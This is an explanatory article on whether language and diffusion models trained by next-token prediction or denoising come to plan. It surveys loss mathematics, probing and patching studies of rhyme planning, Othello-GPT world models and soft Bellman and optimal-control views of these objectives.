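# Do next-token prediction and denoising teach generative models to plan toward goals?

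## What the two training objectives ask of a model

Generative models are computer programs that learn from many examples, such as books or photographs, and produce new examples of the same kind. Two training methods dominate. Language models, the systems behind chatbots, learn by next-token prediction. The model receives the beginning of a text and assigns a probability to every word or word fragment that might come next, and training raises the probability of the one that did. Diffusion models, which produce images, video and increasingly text, learn by denoising. Developers corrupt a clean example, the model tries to restore it, and training brings the model's output closer to the original.

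Neither task specifies a plan or a goal, yet the results often look planned. In an example from Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), the company's language model Claude 3.5 Haiku was completing a couplet whose first line is about a carrot and ends with "grab it". It wrote "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". The last word rhymes and also fits the carrot, which is hard to manage for a writer who only starts looking for a rhyme at the end of the line. The model seems to have chosen "rabbit" first, and Anthropic's researchers found evidence of this inside the network. Yet training had scored the model on one token at a time. Denoisers present the same puzzle. Newman, Zhu and Russakovsky (2026) report in *Video Models Reason Early* that video models solving a maze settle on a route within the first few steps of removing noise.

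Whether such models plan involves several questions, because a network can hold information about a later part of its output without using it, and can use that information without having a goal of its own. Answering any of them starts with what the training rewards.

### Tokens, transformers and hidden states

A language model processes and produces text in tokens, each of which is a word, a piece of a word or a punctuation mark. Each model has a fixed list of tokens, called its vocabulary. OpenAI's gpt-oss models, for example, use one with 201,088 entries. The model outputs only a probability distribution over this vocabulary, which gives each entry a number between zero and one, with all the numbers adding up to one. A separate, very simple routine then picks a token from the distribution.

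Most current language models are transformers, a type of neural network. A transformer turns each token of its input into a vector, a list of numbers, and passes the vectors up through a stack of layers. Each layer computes a new vector at every position from the vectors in the layer below. The vector at a given layer and position is called a hidden state. Researchers can look in the hidden states for any plan that the model has not written out.

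Attention moves information between positions. An attention head (gpt-oss has 64 in every layer) compares the vector at one position with those at other positions, gives each a weight, and returns a weighted mixture of their contents. Next-token predictors also use a causal mask, which lets each position draw only on itself and earlier positions. Without the mask, the model could read off the token it has to predict. In a couplet, every position in the second line can therefore draw on the hidden states at the end of the first line, but those states contain nothing copied from the second line. After the last layer, the network converts each position's hidden state into a probability distribution over the next token.

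### Next-token prediction

The probability of a whole text breaks up exactly into a product of next-token probabilities. This is the chain rule, with the bar read as "given":

P(x₁, x₂, x₃, …) = P(x₁) × P(x₂ | x₁) × P(x₃ | x₁, x₂) × …

The rule is exact and assumes nothing about how the text was composed. Bachmann and Nagarajan (2024) state in *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction* that, as a result, for any distribution over sequences there is a next-token predictor that reproduces it. This includes texts whose writers work out every sentence backwards from its last word. Writing one token at a time therefore doesn't prove that a system fails to plan, but the rule also doesn't guarantee that training will find the right predictor.

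Training minimises the cross-entropy loss. If q stands for the model's probabilities, the loss on a text is

loss = − Σᵢ log q(xᵢ | all tokens before xᵢ)

When the model gives the true next token a probability of 1, the loss is 0. The loss is 0.69 at a probability of 0.5 and 4.6 at 0.01, using natural logarithms.

To see what this rewards, suppose that in some context the training texts continue with "rabbit" 70% of the time and with "habit" 30% of the time. A model that gives "rabbit" a probability of 0.7 pays 0.61 on average. A model that gives it 0.99 pays 1.39, because the penalty on the "habit" cases swamps the small gain on the others. No setting does better than 0.7. The same holds in general, since the average loss splits into two parts:

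average loss = H(p) + KL(p ‖ q)

Here p is the distribution of the data, and H(p) is its entropy, the unpredictability that no model can remove. The second part, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the average of log(p/q) over the data. It is never negative, and it is zero only when q equals p. Making the data as probable as possible is therefore equivalent to minimising the divergence from them. *Large Language Diffusion Models* (Nie, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) treats this equivalence as the principle behind all generative modelling.

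The ideal next-token predictor thus matches the frequencies of the data in every context, rather than looking for the best continuation. If human poets botch one rhyme in ten, a model that never botched one would have a higher loss than a model that botched them at the human rate. *A Mathematical Introduction to Diffusion Models* (Lu, 2026) distinguishes optimisation, which seeks a single point with a good value, from sampling, which has to reproduce a whole distribution. If the probability sits in two separate clumps of equal size, an optimiser may correctly return a point from one of them, but a sampler must visit both equally often. Both training objectives reward the ability to sample, whereas planning is usually associated with optimisation.

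### Teacher forcing and autoregressive sampling

The network receives different inputs in training and in use. In training, called teacher forcing, it always receives the true earlier tokens, even where it would have predicted different ones. The causal mask allows one pass over a thousand-token text to produce a thousand predictions, each conditioned on the real text up to that point. In use, called autoregressive sampling, a sampling routine draws a token from the model's distribution, appends it to the input and runs the network again, so the model builds on its own output. In its basic form, the routine never changes a token after adding it.

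The difference is considerable for a couplet. In training, the model learns to predict the poet's last word from the rest of the line, which already leads up to the rhyme, but when it writes a couplet, it has to write the words that lead up to the rhyme itself.

A common objection to language models rests on this mismatch. If each token has a 1% chance of being wrong, the chance of at least one error in 200 tokens is about 87%. Bachmann and Nagarajan accept the arithmetic but dispute what people conclude from it. The calculation assumes a single correct answer that one wrong token ruins, which fits a route through a graph much better than it fits prose. It also describes a failure to carry out a plan, which can happen even if the model has learned almost perfect next-token probabilities. In that case, a program that checks the model's output for errors and backtracks could still extract the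 right answer. They are more worried about training, because on some tasks teacher forcing does not produce an accurate next-token predictor.

### Denoising

Take a clean example x₀, say an image written as a long list of pixel values. The noising step adds random numbers to it:

x = x₀ + σε

The entries of ε are independent draws from a standard normal distribution, and σ sets the noise level. The network D receives x and σ and returns its guess at the clean example. In the form that Karras, Aittala and colleagues (2022), in *Elucidating the Design Space of Diffusion-Based Generative Models*, use, the loss is the squared error

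loss = ‖D(x, σ) − x₀‖²

averaged over examples and random draws of noise, at many levels of σ.

Many clean examples could have led to the same noisy x, so the network cannot in general recover the right one. The guess with the lowest expected squared error is m = E[x₀ | x], the average of all clean examples that could have produced x, each weighted by its probability given x. This is because the expected squared error of any guess d is ‖d − m‖² plus the variance of those clean examples around m, which does not depend on d.

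Suppose the data consist of two numbers, −1 and +1, equally common, and the noisy value is 0.5. At σ = 1, Bayes' rule gives +1 a probability of 0.73, so the best answer is 0.73 − 0.27 = 0.46, a number that never occurs in the data. With less noise, at σ = 0.5, the same noisy value almost certainly came from +1, and the best answer rises to 0.96. At σ = 3 it is 0.06, close to the dataset's average of 0. Karras and colleagues computed the best answer for CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs, and found that it also approaches the dataset's mean image as the noise grows.

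An ideal denoiser also determines the score, which is the gradient of the log-density of noisy data. The score at x is the direction in which noisy examples become more common fastest. The formula is

∇ log p(x; σ) = (E[x₀ | x] − x) / σ²

Lu's short proof starts from the density of noisy data, which is an average of bell curves, one centred on each clean example. The gradient of a single bell curve at x is its height times (x₀ − x)/σ². Averaging these gradients over the clean examples and dividing by the total density turns the heights into the probabilities of each x₀ given x, so the score is the average of (x₀ − x)/σ², weighted by those probabilities. In the two-number example with σ = 0.5, the score at 0.5 is (0.96 − 0.5)/0.25, or about 1.9, which points towards +1. Statisticians knew this relation long before diffusion models. *Uncertainty in a Single Pass* (2026) calls it Tweedie's formula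 and credits it to Robbins in 1956 and Efron in 2011.

The score turns a denoiser into a generator. Sampling starts from pure noise and lowers σ in small steps. Karras and colleagues start at σ = 80 and end near 0.002, for images whose pixel values have a standard deviation of 0.5. In their simplest scheme, going from σ = 10 to σ = 9 moves x a tenth of the way towards the network's current estimate of the clean image, and the network then makes a new estimate from the new x. Early estimates are blurry averages over many possible images. As σ falls, fewer clean images remain compatible with x, and the average sharpens into one of them. Lu shows that with an exact score and steps small enough for their error to be negligible, the finished samples follow the distribution of the data, which is also the target of next-token prediction.

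*The Principles of Diffusion Models* (Lai, Song and colleagues, 2025) traces how the method developed. In 2005, Aapo Hyvärinen showed how to fit a model of the score without knowing the true score, using only samples. In 2011, Pascal Vincent showed that training on a denoising task reaches the same optimum and avoids a derivative that takes a lot of computation. Jascha Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues proposed in 2015 to generate data by learning to reverse a gradual process of corruption. Jonathan Ho and colleagues developed that idea in 2020 into the denoising diffusion probabilistic model, whose network predicts the added noise ε, which is equivalent to predicting x₀ because x is known. Yang Song and Stefano Ermon had trained one network in 2019 to estimate scores at many noise levels. The two lines of work had developed largely independently, as *Generative Models* (2026) notes, before Song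 and colleagues described both in a single framework of differential equations.

Many video models use a closely related objective called flow matching. The noisy example is a straight-line mixture of clean video and noise, x = (1 − t)x₀ + tε, and the network learns to predict the difference ε − x₀. The best prediction is again an average over the clean examples that could have produced x. Subtracting t times that prediction from x gives the estimate of the clean video that Newman and colleagues used to track how a route formed.

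### Denoising for text

Masked diffusion models corrupt text by hiding tokens rather than adding Gaussian noise, because the entries of a vocabulary have no natural order or distance. Nie and colleagues trained such a model, LLaDA, with 8 billion parameters on 2.3 trillion tokens. For each training text, they drew a number t between 0 and 1 and gave each token a probability t of being replaced by a mask symbol. The network has no causal mask, so it uses the visible tokens on both sides to predict all the hidden ones at once. The loss is the cross-entropy on the hidden tokens divided by t. Without the division, texts with few hidden tokens would contribute little to the loss.

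This loss is an upper bound on the negative log-probability of the text, so lowering it pushes the model towards the distribution of the data, as next-token training does. The bound depends on the masking rate being random. Older masked language models such as BERT hid a fixed share of the tokens, and they learned to fill gaps without defining a distribution over whole texts.

The ideal model predicts a separate distribution for each hidden token, given the visible ones. Suppose two adjacent tokens are hidden, and in the data they are "San Diego" half the time and "New York" the other half. The ideal model gives "San" and "New" even odds in the first position, and "Diego" and "York" even odds in the second. A sampler that fills both positions at once will therefore write "San York" or "New Diego" half the time. If it fills one position and then runs the network again, the model will predict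 the other token correctly.

Generation therefore takes several rounds. LLaDA starts with a fully masked answer. In each round it predicts every masked token, keeps some of the predictions and masks the rest again, choosing which to mask either at random or by lowest confidence. Training doesn't fix the order in which tokens are filled in, so the last word of a line may appear before the first.

Masked training has a form of teacher forcing, since the visible tokens are always the true ones. *Revise, Don't Freeze* (2026) links this to LLaDA's weakness in use, which is that it rarely corrects its earlier choices because it never had its own mistakes as context in training. The model could in principle revise those choices, since the loss covers only hidden positions and doesn't require it to keep visible tokens.

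### What the losses leave open

Most models that people use have been trained on more than prediction. Microsoft AI (2026) writes that the predictive stages give its model MAI-Thinking-1 "broad predictive competence and knowledge" but leave its behavior unspecified. Developers shape behavior in post-training, with instructions, preferences or rewards. Claude 3.5 Haiku, the commercial model that wrote the rabbit couplet, has also been through post-training, so the couplet alone cannot show what next-token prediction achieves by itself.

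The training objective of diffusion models can be derived from the mathematics of steering, but this doesn't show that the models plan. *An optimal control perspective on diffusion-based generative modeling* (Berner, Richter and Ullrich, 2022) derives the objective from optimal control theory, which studies how to steer a system to minimize a chosen quantity. In this derivation, the ideal steering is the score, up to a scaling factor. *Generative Diffusion From An Action Principle* (Premkumar, 2023) reaches score matching by a similar route, with the tools physicists use to derive the path of a particle. An action principle also describes the path of a thrown ball, which does no planning. Both results describe the problem that the ideal denoiser solves, and they don't show how a network arrives at its answer.

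The losses also constrain a model's behaviour only on its training inputs. A couplet about a carrot and a rabbit may well be new, and a model's response to a new prompt depends on the procedure it learned. Different procedures can do about equally well on the training data. In *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training*, Wen, Wu and colleagues gave language models a few solved arithmetic problems whose answers ran 1, 2, 3, and then asked for 68 − 60. A model that continues the pattern answers 4, and a model that subtracts answers 8. OLMo3 32B, an open model, was right on 81% of such questions after 2.17 trillion tokens of training, on none after 2.19 trillion, and on 81.7% after 2.21 trillion. Its accuracy on ordinary benchmarks changed smoothly throughout. Wen and colleagues infer from this behaviour that distinct circuits compete inside the network. Even without that inference, the results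 show the model switching rules with little sign of the change in the usual measures of progress. Cross-entropy and squared error determine which outputs are right, but any computation that produces those outputs gets the same loss, whether or not it involves planning.

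## What counts as planning, and what only resembles it

Whether a network's computation counts as planning depends on the definition of planning. Classical planning, a branch of AI research, defines a plan exactly, and *Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics* (2026) uses that definition. A planning task has a set of states, a set of actions, a starting state, a set of goal states G, and a transition function γ, where γ(s, a) is the state that follows from taking action a in state s, and is undefined if a is impossible in s. A plan is a list of actions, and it is valid if each action is possible in the state reached by the actions before it and the final state is in G. In a maze, the states are squares, the actions are steps, and a valid plan is any list of steps that avoids the walls and ends at the exit.

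This defines the plan but not the planning. Someone who wanders out of a maze by luck has also produced a valid list of steps. Many definitions therefore add a condition on the process, as *An investigation of model-free planning* (2019) notes: a planner deliberates with a model of its environment, typically by considering possible future situations, and chooses its actions accordingly. It is hard to say whether a network with no explicit model could meet that condition. It helps to split the word into several claims, here roughly from weakest to strongest:

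- **Information about the future:** an observer could predict a later part of the output from the network's hidden states.
- **Lookahead:** the network uses information about a later part of the output to choose an earlier part.
- **Search:** the network generates several candidate continuations, compares them and chooses among them.
- **Planning toward a goal:** the network selects outputs because they lead to an outcome, and selects different ones when another route leads there.
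- **Having a goal of its own:** the network pursues an outcome that neither the prompt nor the text it imitates has supplied.

### Information about the future

Researchers usually look for planning with a probe, a small classifier trained to read one piece of information from a model's hidden states. In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) apply probes to couplets. They call a hidden state a "planning-compatible representation" if a probe can read the upcoming rhyme word from it substantially better than from hidden states at other positions.

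A probe's success at predicting a model's future tokens is little evidence by itself that the model plans. Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, imagine a model that outputs 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on. A probe could probably predict many of its future tokens, but counting in twos takes no planning. Ma and Rui raise a more mundane explanation for a probe's success on couplets. If the first line ends in "fright", attention may carry information about that word into the hidden state at the line break. A probe there could then guess that "night" is coming, even if nothing later in the network uses that hidden state.

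Ustaomeroglu, Askin and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Planning in Language Models*, study the planning horizon, meaning how far ahead a model plans before it produces its next token. They compress the hidden states of the prompt into one of a limited number of codes, and do the same for the final hidden state behind each generated token. Then they compute the mutual information between the two codes, summing over all pairs:

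I(A; B) = Σ p(a, b) log [ p(a, b) / (p(a) p(b)) ]

The mutual information is zero if the codes are independent. If each side has two equally common codes and they always match, it is log 2, or about 0.69. A value that stays high for tokens far from the prompt suggests a long horizon. In experiments by Ustaomeroglu and colleagues, the value fell quickly on sentences from an artificial grammar but not on a route-finding task. They don't treat mutual information as a direct measure of planning, and they compare values only within one experiment. They are right to be careful, because a model that counts up in twos from a number in the prompt would have a very long horizon by this measure, since the prompt determines every later token.

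### Lookahead

Showing that a network uses what it holds takes an intervention. Hanna and Ameisen define latent planning, which happens in hidden states and not in written text, by two conditions. The model must have an internal representation of some token or concept that

1. causes the model to output that token or concept later than the next position (forward planning), and
2. causes the model to write a context in which it fits (backward planning).

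Their example of meeting the first condition but not the second is "The capital of Texas is Austin". A model may already represent "Austin" when it reads "Texas", and deleting that representation may stop it from writing "Austin" later, which meets the first condition. But the model would probably have written "is" even without that representation, so the second condition isn't met.

Ma and Rui test the first condition with their stricter notion, the "causally active planning site". They replace a hidden state with one from a run leading to a different rhyme, a technique called activation patching, and check whether the output moves substantially toward that rhyme. Probes found rhyme information at the line break in several large models, but patching there redirected the rhyme only in Gemma-3-27B, so a site can meet the looser notion without meeting the stricter one. Even a successful patch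 doesn't establish the second condition, because the last word could change without the earlier words having been chosen to lead up to it.

Nainani, Watts and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models*, come closer to testing both. They suppress a feature, which is a direction in the hidden states that represents a word or concept, and require three effects: the next token changes, at least one token between it and the planned word changes, and the planned word disappears. If the planned word already appears in the prompt, or if the suppression produces nonsense, they record "can't say". Their test is still incomplete because the words in between may change without fitting the planned word any better. Hanna and Ameisen found this when they steered models toward a new rhyme by strengthening its features. The rest of the line changed, but the new wording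 made the new rhyme no more likely than the old wording did.

It also matters where the intervention works. Jacopin (2026) points out in *Planning or Improvisation?* that if it works only just before the rhyme word, it may just be pushing the output toward that word. The model could still be improvising, picking a rhyme only when the line needs one. Evidence of planning would be an effect at the line break, before the model has written any of the second line, together with a representation of the planned word there.

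### Search

*Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?* (2026) defines search in written plans as constructing several competing actions or continuations at a decision point. Choosing from a list of available actions doesn't count, and neither does trying something new after the first attempt fails. The same definition works for hidden states, so a language model isn't searching merely because it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary at every step. To show search inside a network, researchers would have to find the candidates, find something that ranks them by where they lead, and show that changing the ranking changes the choice.

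Branch awareness, the other property that Ustaomeroglu and colleagues study, concerns only the candidates. They gave models graphs with two correct routes and a decoy route that shared no nodes with them. When a model found one correct route, they measured how much information its hidden states held about the other. In models trained on next-token prediction, the hidden states had 7.6 times as much mutual information with the unused correct route as with the decoy when routes were four nodes long, and 1.45 times as much when they were six. The hidden states therefore carry information about the unused route, but a network that only marked every node with a connection to the goal might show the same pattern without comparing routes.

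The couplet about the carrot raises the same problem. Claude 3.5 Haiku had features for both "rabbit" and "habit" active before it wrote the second line, and *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) counts this as a limited form of trying out alternatives before acting. The active features show that the model had alternatives, but not that it compared the lines each would lead to.

### Planning toward a goal

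Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, set a demanding standard, under which an agent plans if it forms plans, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and is influenced by them when it acts. They studied a network that plays Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes onto targets, where one bad push can make the puzzle unsolvable. Using probes, they could read from the network's hidden states where it would push each box. In one puzzle, the decoded plan first followed an appealing but impossible route, then changed to a longer one that worked. Editing these internal plans changed what the agent did. Because the network learned from rewards, these results are not evidence about predictive training, but they are a good example of what evidence for planning looks like under this standard.

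Good results are weaker evidence of planning. *An investigation of model-free planning* found that such agents solve considerably more puzzles when they get extra thinking time before the first move, which looks like planning. But complex learned heuristics might produce the same behaviour, so Bush and colleagues examined the agent's internals. A better behavioural test is to block the agent's usual route and see whether it finds another way to the same goal.

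To count as the network's own, a goal would have to persist when the prompt changes, as well as when the route to the goal changes. Working toward a rhyme because someone asked for a couplet does not meet that standard.

### Knowing the board is not choosing a move

To predict consequences, a planner needs a world model, an internal representation of the state of things and how it changes. But a network can have a world model without planning, and the clearest case comes from the board game Othello. Two players place discs on an 8 × 8 board, flip the opposing discs they trap, and try to finish with the majority. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a small transformer, Othello-GPT, on 20 million games of random legal moves. The training data listed only the squares played, such as "A4", and included neither the rules nor a board. After training, the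 model's top prediction was illegal 0.01% of the time, down from 93%. Memorisation doesn't explain this, because when Li and colleagues trained another copy without any of the games that begin with one of the four possible opening moves, its error rate on unseen games was still only 0.02%.

Their probes could read the state of each square from the hidden states with an error of 1.7% at the best layer, compared with about 26% for an untrained network. These probes were small neural networks, since linear ones did poorly, and *Agentic Large Language Models* warns that such a probe may have computed the board on its own. Interventions address much of that worry. Li and colleagues altered the hidden states until the probe read a board with one square changed. The network's predicted moves then matched the altered board with an average of 0.12 errors per position, compared with 2.68 for its original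 predictions. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, later found that a linear probe exceeds 99% accuracy if it classifies discs as "mine" and "yours" instead of black and white. Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, extended the result to seven language models. The world model may be incomplete, however. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025) tested how models extrapolate from little information and found that on Othello they lean toward the set of legal next moves.

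Othello-GPT does not choose moves by their consequences. Because its training moves were random, it learns to give every legal move the same probability, as *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) describes. In a position with ten legal moves, the winning move and the worst blunder each get about 10%. The network uses its internal representation of the board to determine which moves are legal, and its task doesn't require it to represent who will win.

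### Plans in hidden states and plans on the page

Current language models also write out plans in reasoning text that comes before the answer. *What We Talk About When We Talk About LLM Planning* (2026) compares the same models with this written reasoning switched off and on. When it is on, the models are instructed to list candidates, check them, and stop once the answer is settled. A model that follows these instructions is searching, but its candidates are in the text, available at every later position, so no hidden state has to contain the whole plan before the model writes it down. Success with thousands of tokens of reasoning is therefore good evidence that the model can search with the help of its own text, but poor evidence about latent planning. Written reasoning also makes latent planning harder to test for. If a model has listed "rabbit" and "habit" in its reasoning, we would expect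 to find "rabbit" in the hidden states at the line break whether or not the model was planning there, and Nainani and colleagues would have to record "can't say".

Showing that a written plan guides a model's actions also takes a causal test. *Evaluating Large Language Models as Live Strategic Agents* (2026) examined 946 turn summaries from language models playing Risk, a board game about conquering territories. Gemini's plans mentioned the final objective 58.5% of the time, while those of Claude, Kimi and GPT-5.1 each did so at most 3.1% of the time. Overall, the models gained an average of 5.2 territories on turns when their plans mentioned the objective and 4.1 on other turns. A stronger position could explain this difference, because Gemini mentioned the objective more often when it already held more territory, and holding more territory may make conquest easier. A more direct test would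 be to edit the written plan and see whether the model's moves change to match.

### Hard cases

Suppose a model has seen one maze a thousand times and has memorised the correct route. The steps it outputs form a valid plan in the classical sense, and a probe might well predict the last turn from the first hidden state. But if someone blocks a corridor on that route, the model still outputs the same steps, which now lead into a wall. It has information about later steps, and perhaps a representation that causes them, but it does not choose steps because they lead to the exit.

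**"An" before "accountant".** Given "Someone who handles financial records is", a model that writes "an" seems to have settled on "accountant" already. Hanna and Ameisen found features for the noun active at "is" in Qwen-3 models, and deleting them made the correct "an" less likely. This effect became much weaker when they blocked every route through other features, so most of it seems to pass through features that promote the article, rather than directly from the noun features to "an". They also tested "There were 5 dogs but 4 left. Now there", where the model has to work out the number 1 before it can choose "is" over "are". This example answers the objection that the model treats "an accountant" as a single long word, because it is unlikely to treat "is 1" that way. Their steering results are harder to reconcile with planning, since steering a model with the noun's features often produced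 the noun but seldom the article. On balance, this is lookahead of one word, and no one has shown that it involves search.

A chess player can avoid some blunders by following a rule instead of looking ahead. For example, a player who never uses the queen to capture a pawn defended by another pawn won't lose the queen to that second pawn, even without considering the opponent's reply. The player doesn't need foresight, because someone else devised the rule or training selected it. Positions where the rule gives the wrong answer can reveal that the player is relying on it. In one such position, the defending pawn can't recapture because that would expose its own king to attack. But a longer list of rules could cover each exception, so behaviour alone can't show whether a model is planning. Researchers have to look inside the model for a representation of the opponent's reply and test whether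 changing it changes the move.

**Copying someone who planned.** Li and colleagues also trained Othello-GPT on about 112,000 championship games, whose players presumably were trying to win. The predicted move depended mostly on the squares that made it legal when the network was trained on random games, but on many other squares as well when it was trained on championship games. Li and colleagues take this to mean that the championship-trained network learned to make strategically good moves. It may have done so by recognising what experts tend to play in similar positions, without predicting what happens next. Unfamiliar positions could help distinguish this from planning, because experts' habits are a poor guide there but their calculations still work. A model that still predicts expert moves accurately in those positions may have to do some of the calculating itself. It would then be planning,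 but toward a goal that it attributes to the players.

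## How much of the future an ideal predictor must represent

A model that predicted expert moves perfectly would have to match the results of the experts' calculations, even if it did no calculating of its own. A similar demand applies to all text, and it follows from the arithmetic of next-token probabilities:

1. The training data give every complete text some probability.
2. The probability of an opening is the sum of the probabilities of all the complete texts that begin with it.
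3. The correct probability of a next token is therefore a ratio: the total for texts that begin with the opening plus that token, divided by the total for texts that begin with the opening.
4. The average training loss is lowest only when the model outputs this ratio in every context that occurs in the data.

If Z(s) stands for the total probability of all complete texts that begin with s, the correct probability of the token a after s is

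P(a | s) = Z(s + a) / Z(s)

*Limitations of Autoregressive Models and Their Alternatives* (Lin, Jaech and colleagues, 2021) writes the probability of a next token as the total probability of all continuations that begin with it. After "Someone who handles financial records is", most continuations that begin with "an" presumably go on to mention an accountant. A model that gives "an" the correct probability therefore reflects how likely "accountant" is before the word appears. In this sense, a perfect next-token predictor behaves as if it had looked ahead at the possible continuations, though not to find the best one.

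### Conditioning on success

Suppose players in a set of recorded games open with move A or move B equally often. Those who open with A win 10% of the time, and those who open with B win 40% of the time. A developer throws away the lost games and trains a model on the rest. In 1,000 games, 500 with each opening, A leads to 50 wins and B to 200. B is therefore the opening move in 200 of the 250 winning games, so the ideal predictor gives it a probability of 80%, whereas a player who wanted to win as often as possible would choose B every time.

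Conditioning on success improves play without making it optimal. If the result of each game still depends on chance, a model that opens with B 80% of the time wins 34% of its games, compared with 25% for the original players and 40% for a player who always chooses B. The model sometimes opens with the worse move because it imitates winning games, and one in five of those opens that way. If the developer repeats the procedure on the model's own games, the probability of B rises to 94%, because each round multiplies the odds of B by four. After many rounds, the model would almost always choose B.

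A model could also reach 80% by counting first moves, without representing the rest of the game. It wouldn't need to look ahead, because the developer decided whether to keep each game only after it was over. Counting doesn't work for positions that aren't in the records, and most long texts are similarly new to a model.

### Total reward and soft value

The sum over continuations has the same form as an equation from reinforcement learning, the branch of AI that trains systems with rewards. An energy-based model gives each complete text y a score R(y) and a probability proportional to exp(R(y)). *Autoregressive Language Models are Secretly Energy-Based Models* (Blondel, Sander and colleagues, 2025) treats R as a total reward and shows how to convert such a model into a next-token predictor.

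Suppose the total reward is a sum of rewards r(s, a), one for each token a added to a text s. Let W(s) be the total weight of all the ways to finish s, where each way has a weight of exp(its remaining reward). Since the exponential of a sum is a product, sorting the continuations by their first token gives

W(s) = Σₐ exp(r(s, a)) × W(s + a)

The probability of a is its share of this sum. Taking logarithms, with V(s) = log W(s), turns the result into three short equations:

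q(s, a) = r(s, a) + V(s + a)

V(s) = log Σₐ exp(q(s, a))

P(a | s) = exp(q(s, a) − V(s))

A network computes a score q, called a logit, for each possible next token before converting the scores into probabilities. Each logit is the sum of an immediate reward r and a term V for the value of everything that might follow. For the token that ends the text, nothing follows, so q equals r.

The first two equations are the soft Bellman equation. The ordinary Bellman equation, the standard way to find an optimal sequence of decisions by working backwards from the end, has a maximum where the soft version has the logarithm of a sum. In reinforcement learning terms, the text so far is the state and the next token is the action, as *Distributional Reinforcement Learning for Energy-Based Sequential Models* (2019) had already pointed out.

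The game example shows how soft values differ from ordinary ones. Suppose each opening has ten equally common endings, of which one wins after A and four win after B. If wins have a reward of 0 and losses have a reward so low that their weight is practically zero, then V is log 1 = 0 after A and log 4 ≈ 1.39 after B, and the equations give B a probability of 4/5, as before. The ordinary Bellman equation gives both openings a value of 0, because a player who could choose the ending would win after either. The soft value is higher for B only because B leads to more ways of winning.

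This matters for post-training, where developers often reward a model while penalising it for drifting from its original distribution. Blondel and colleagues give the known ideal solution, which multiplies the original probability of each complete text by exp(R), where R is the text's reward, and then rescales. If the model writes the whole game, ending included, a reward of 1 for a win raises the probability of B from 50% to 59%, and a reward of 3 raises it to 75%. However large the reward, the probability doesn't exceed 80%, because winning games that open with A receive the same reward.

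However, how much of a logit counts as future value depends on the choice of reward. One choice is the logarithm of each token's correct next-token probability, which Dai and Du (2026), in *An Energy-Based Perspective on Machine Learning*, use with the sign reversed to describe language models as energy-based. With this reward, the remaining weights add up to 1 in every context, so V is 0 everywhere and the value term disappears, although the model and its probabilities are the same. The decomposition is therefore informative when something outside the model fixes the reward, such as the result of a game or a developer's scoring rule. It can't establish by itself that part of a trained network computes a value.

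Blondel and colleagues also prove that, if the models can represent any function, training on next tokens and training on scores for whole texts reach the same lowest loss. They checked this on artificial languages small enough to compute the sum over all texts exactly. They trained one transformer to score whole texts and another, with a causal mask, to predict next tokens. The two had very similar loss curves throughout training and reached the same loss. When they applied the soft Bellman equation to the whole-text model's scores, the results matched the next-token model's logits.

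They also show that if no logit is off by more than ε, the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two distributions over texts of up to T tokens is at most 2Tε. For 100 tokens and errors of up to 0.01, the bound is 2, which would be a large divergence. The errors may partly cancel in practice, but at this length the bound gives a strong guarantee only if they are much smaller than 0.01.

### Steering noise towards data

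An ideal denoiser also computes a similar sum, because its output averages over every clean example that could have produced the noisy one. That output therefore depends on every possible endpoint of the sampling process.

Berner and colleagues express this as a problem of steering. In the simplest case, a point starts out as pure noise and receives random kicks until the process ends. A controller can push it by an amount u, at a cost of ½‖u‖² per unit of time. At the end, the controller pays a further −log p(x₀), where p(x₀) is the density of clean data at the point's final position, so it is expensive to finish where data are rare. The lowest expected total cost from position x at noise level σ turns out to be

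V(x, σ) = −log p(x; σ)

For costs of this type, the lowest expected total, V, is minus the logarithm of the average of exp(−final cost) over all the places where the kicks alone might take the point. Here exp(−final cost) is the density of clean data, and its average over the kicks is the density of noisy data. The best push is the score multiplied by the strength of the kicks, which points in the direction in which V falls fastest. V also obeys the Hamilton–Jacobi–Bellman equation, the continuous-time counterpart of the Bellman equation.

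If the starting noise has the right distribution, a controller that pushes in this way makes the finished points follow the distribution of the data. The penalty on pushing keeps it from sending every point to the most common example. With a smaller penalty, the points would bunch up where data are most common. The ideal denoiser solves an optimisation problem, but the problem is set up so that solving it means sampling faithfully from the data distribution.

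The same mathematics works without a controller. Premkumar imagines a drop of ink in still water that, by an enormous coincidence, collects into a small cloud instead of spreading out. In 1931 Erwin Schrödinger worked out the most likely way for this to happen, which is ordinary diffusion with an extra drift. Premkumar shows that if the starting distribution is a spread-out version of the final one, the extra drift is proportional to the score. The drift comes entirely from conditioning on where the ink ended up, and no particle is aiming for the cloud. Similarly, the preference for B came from keeping only the games that ended in a win.

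### A denoiser with two possible endings

The dataset of two equally common numbers, −1 and +1, is simple enough to solve completely. A noisy value x is exp(2x/σ²) times as likely to have come from +1 as from −1, which follows from dividing one bell curve by the other. The average of the two numbers, weighted by these odds, is

D(x, σ) = tanh(x/σ²)

The function tanh rises smoothly from −1 to +1 and is 0 at x = 0. *Score Shocks* (2026) derives the score for two clumps of any width, and this denoiser follows when the width is zero.

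| Noisy value x | Ideal guess at σ = 2 | Score at σ = 2 | Ideal guess at σ = 0.5 | Score at σ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.02 | −0.02 | 0.38 | 1.12 |
| 0.5 | 0.12 | −0.09 | 0.96 | 1.86 |
| 1.0 | 0.24 | −0.19 | 1.00 | 0.00 |

At σ = 2, a noisy value of 0.5 favours +1 by odds of only 56 to 44, so the ideal guess is close to the middle and the score points back towards 0. At σ = 0.5, the score at the same value points towards +1. *Video prediction using score-based conditional density estimation* (2024) describes this reversal for two points, with the score leading to the middle when noise is high and to the nearer point when it is low. The change happens at σ = 1, where the density of noisy data goes from one peak to two. A paper from 2026, *How Out-of-Equilibrium Phase Transitions can Seed Pattern Formation in Trained Diffusion Models*, treats the change as a bifurcation, in which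 one stable state splits into two, and the outputs of real denoisers also settle on an outcome gradually as the noise falls.

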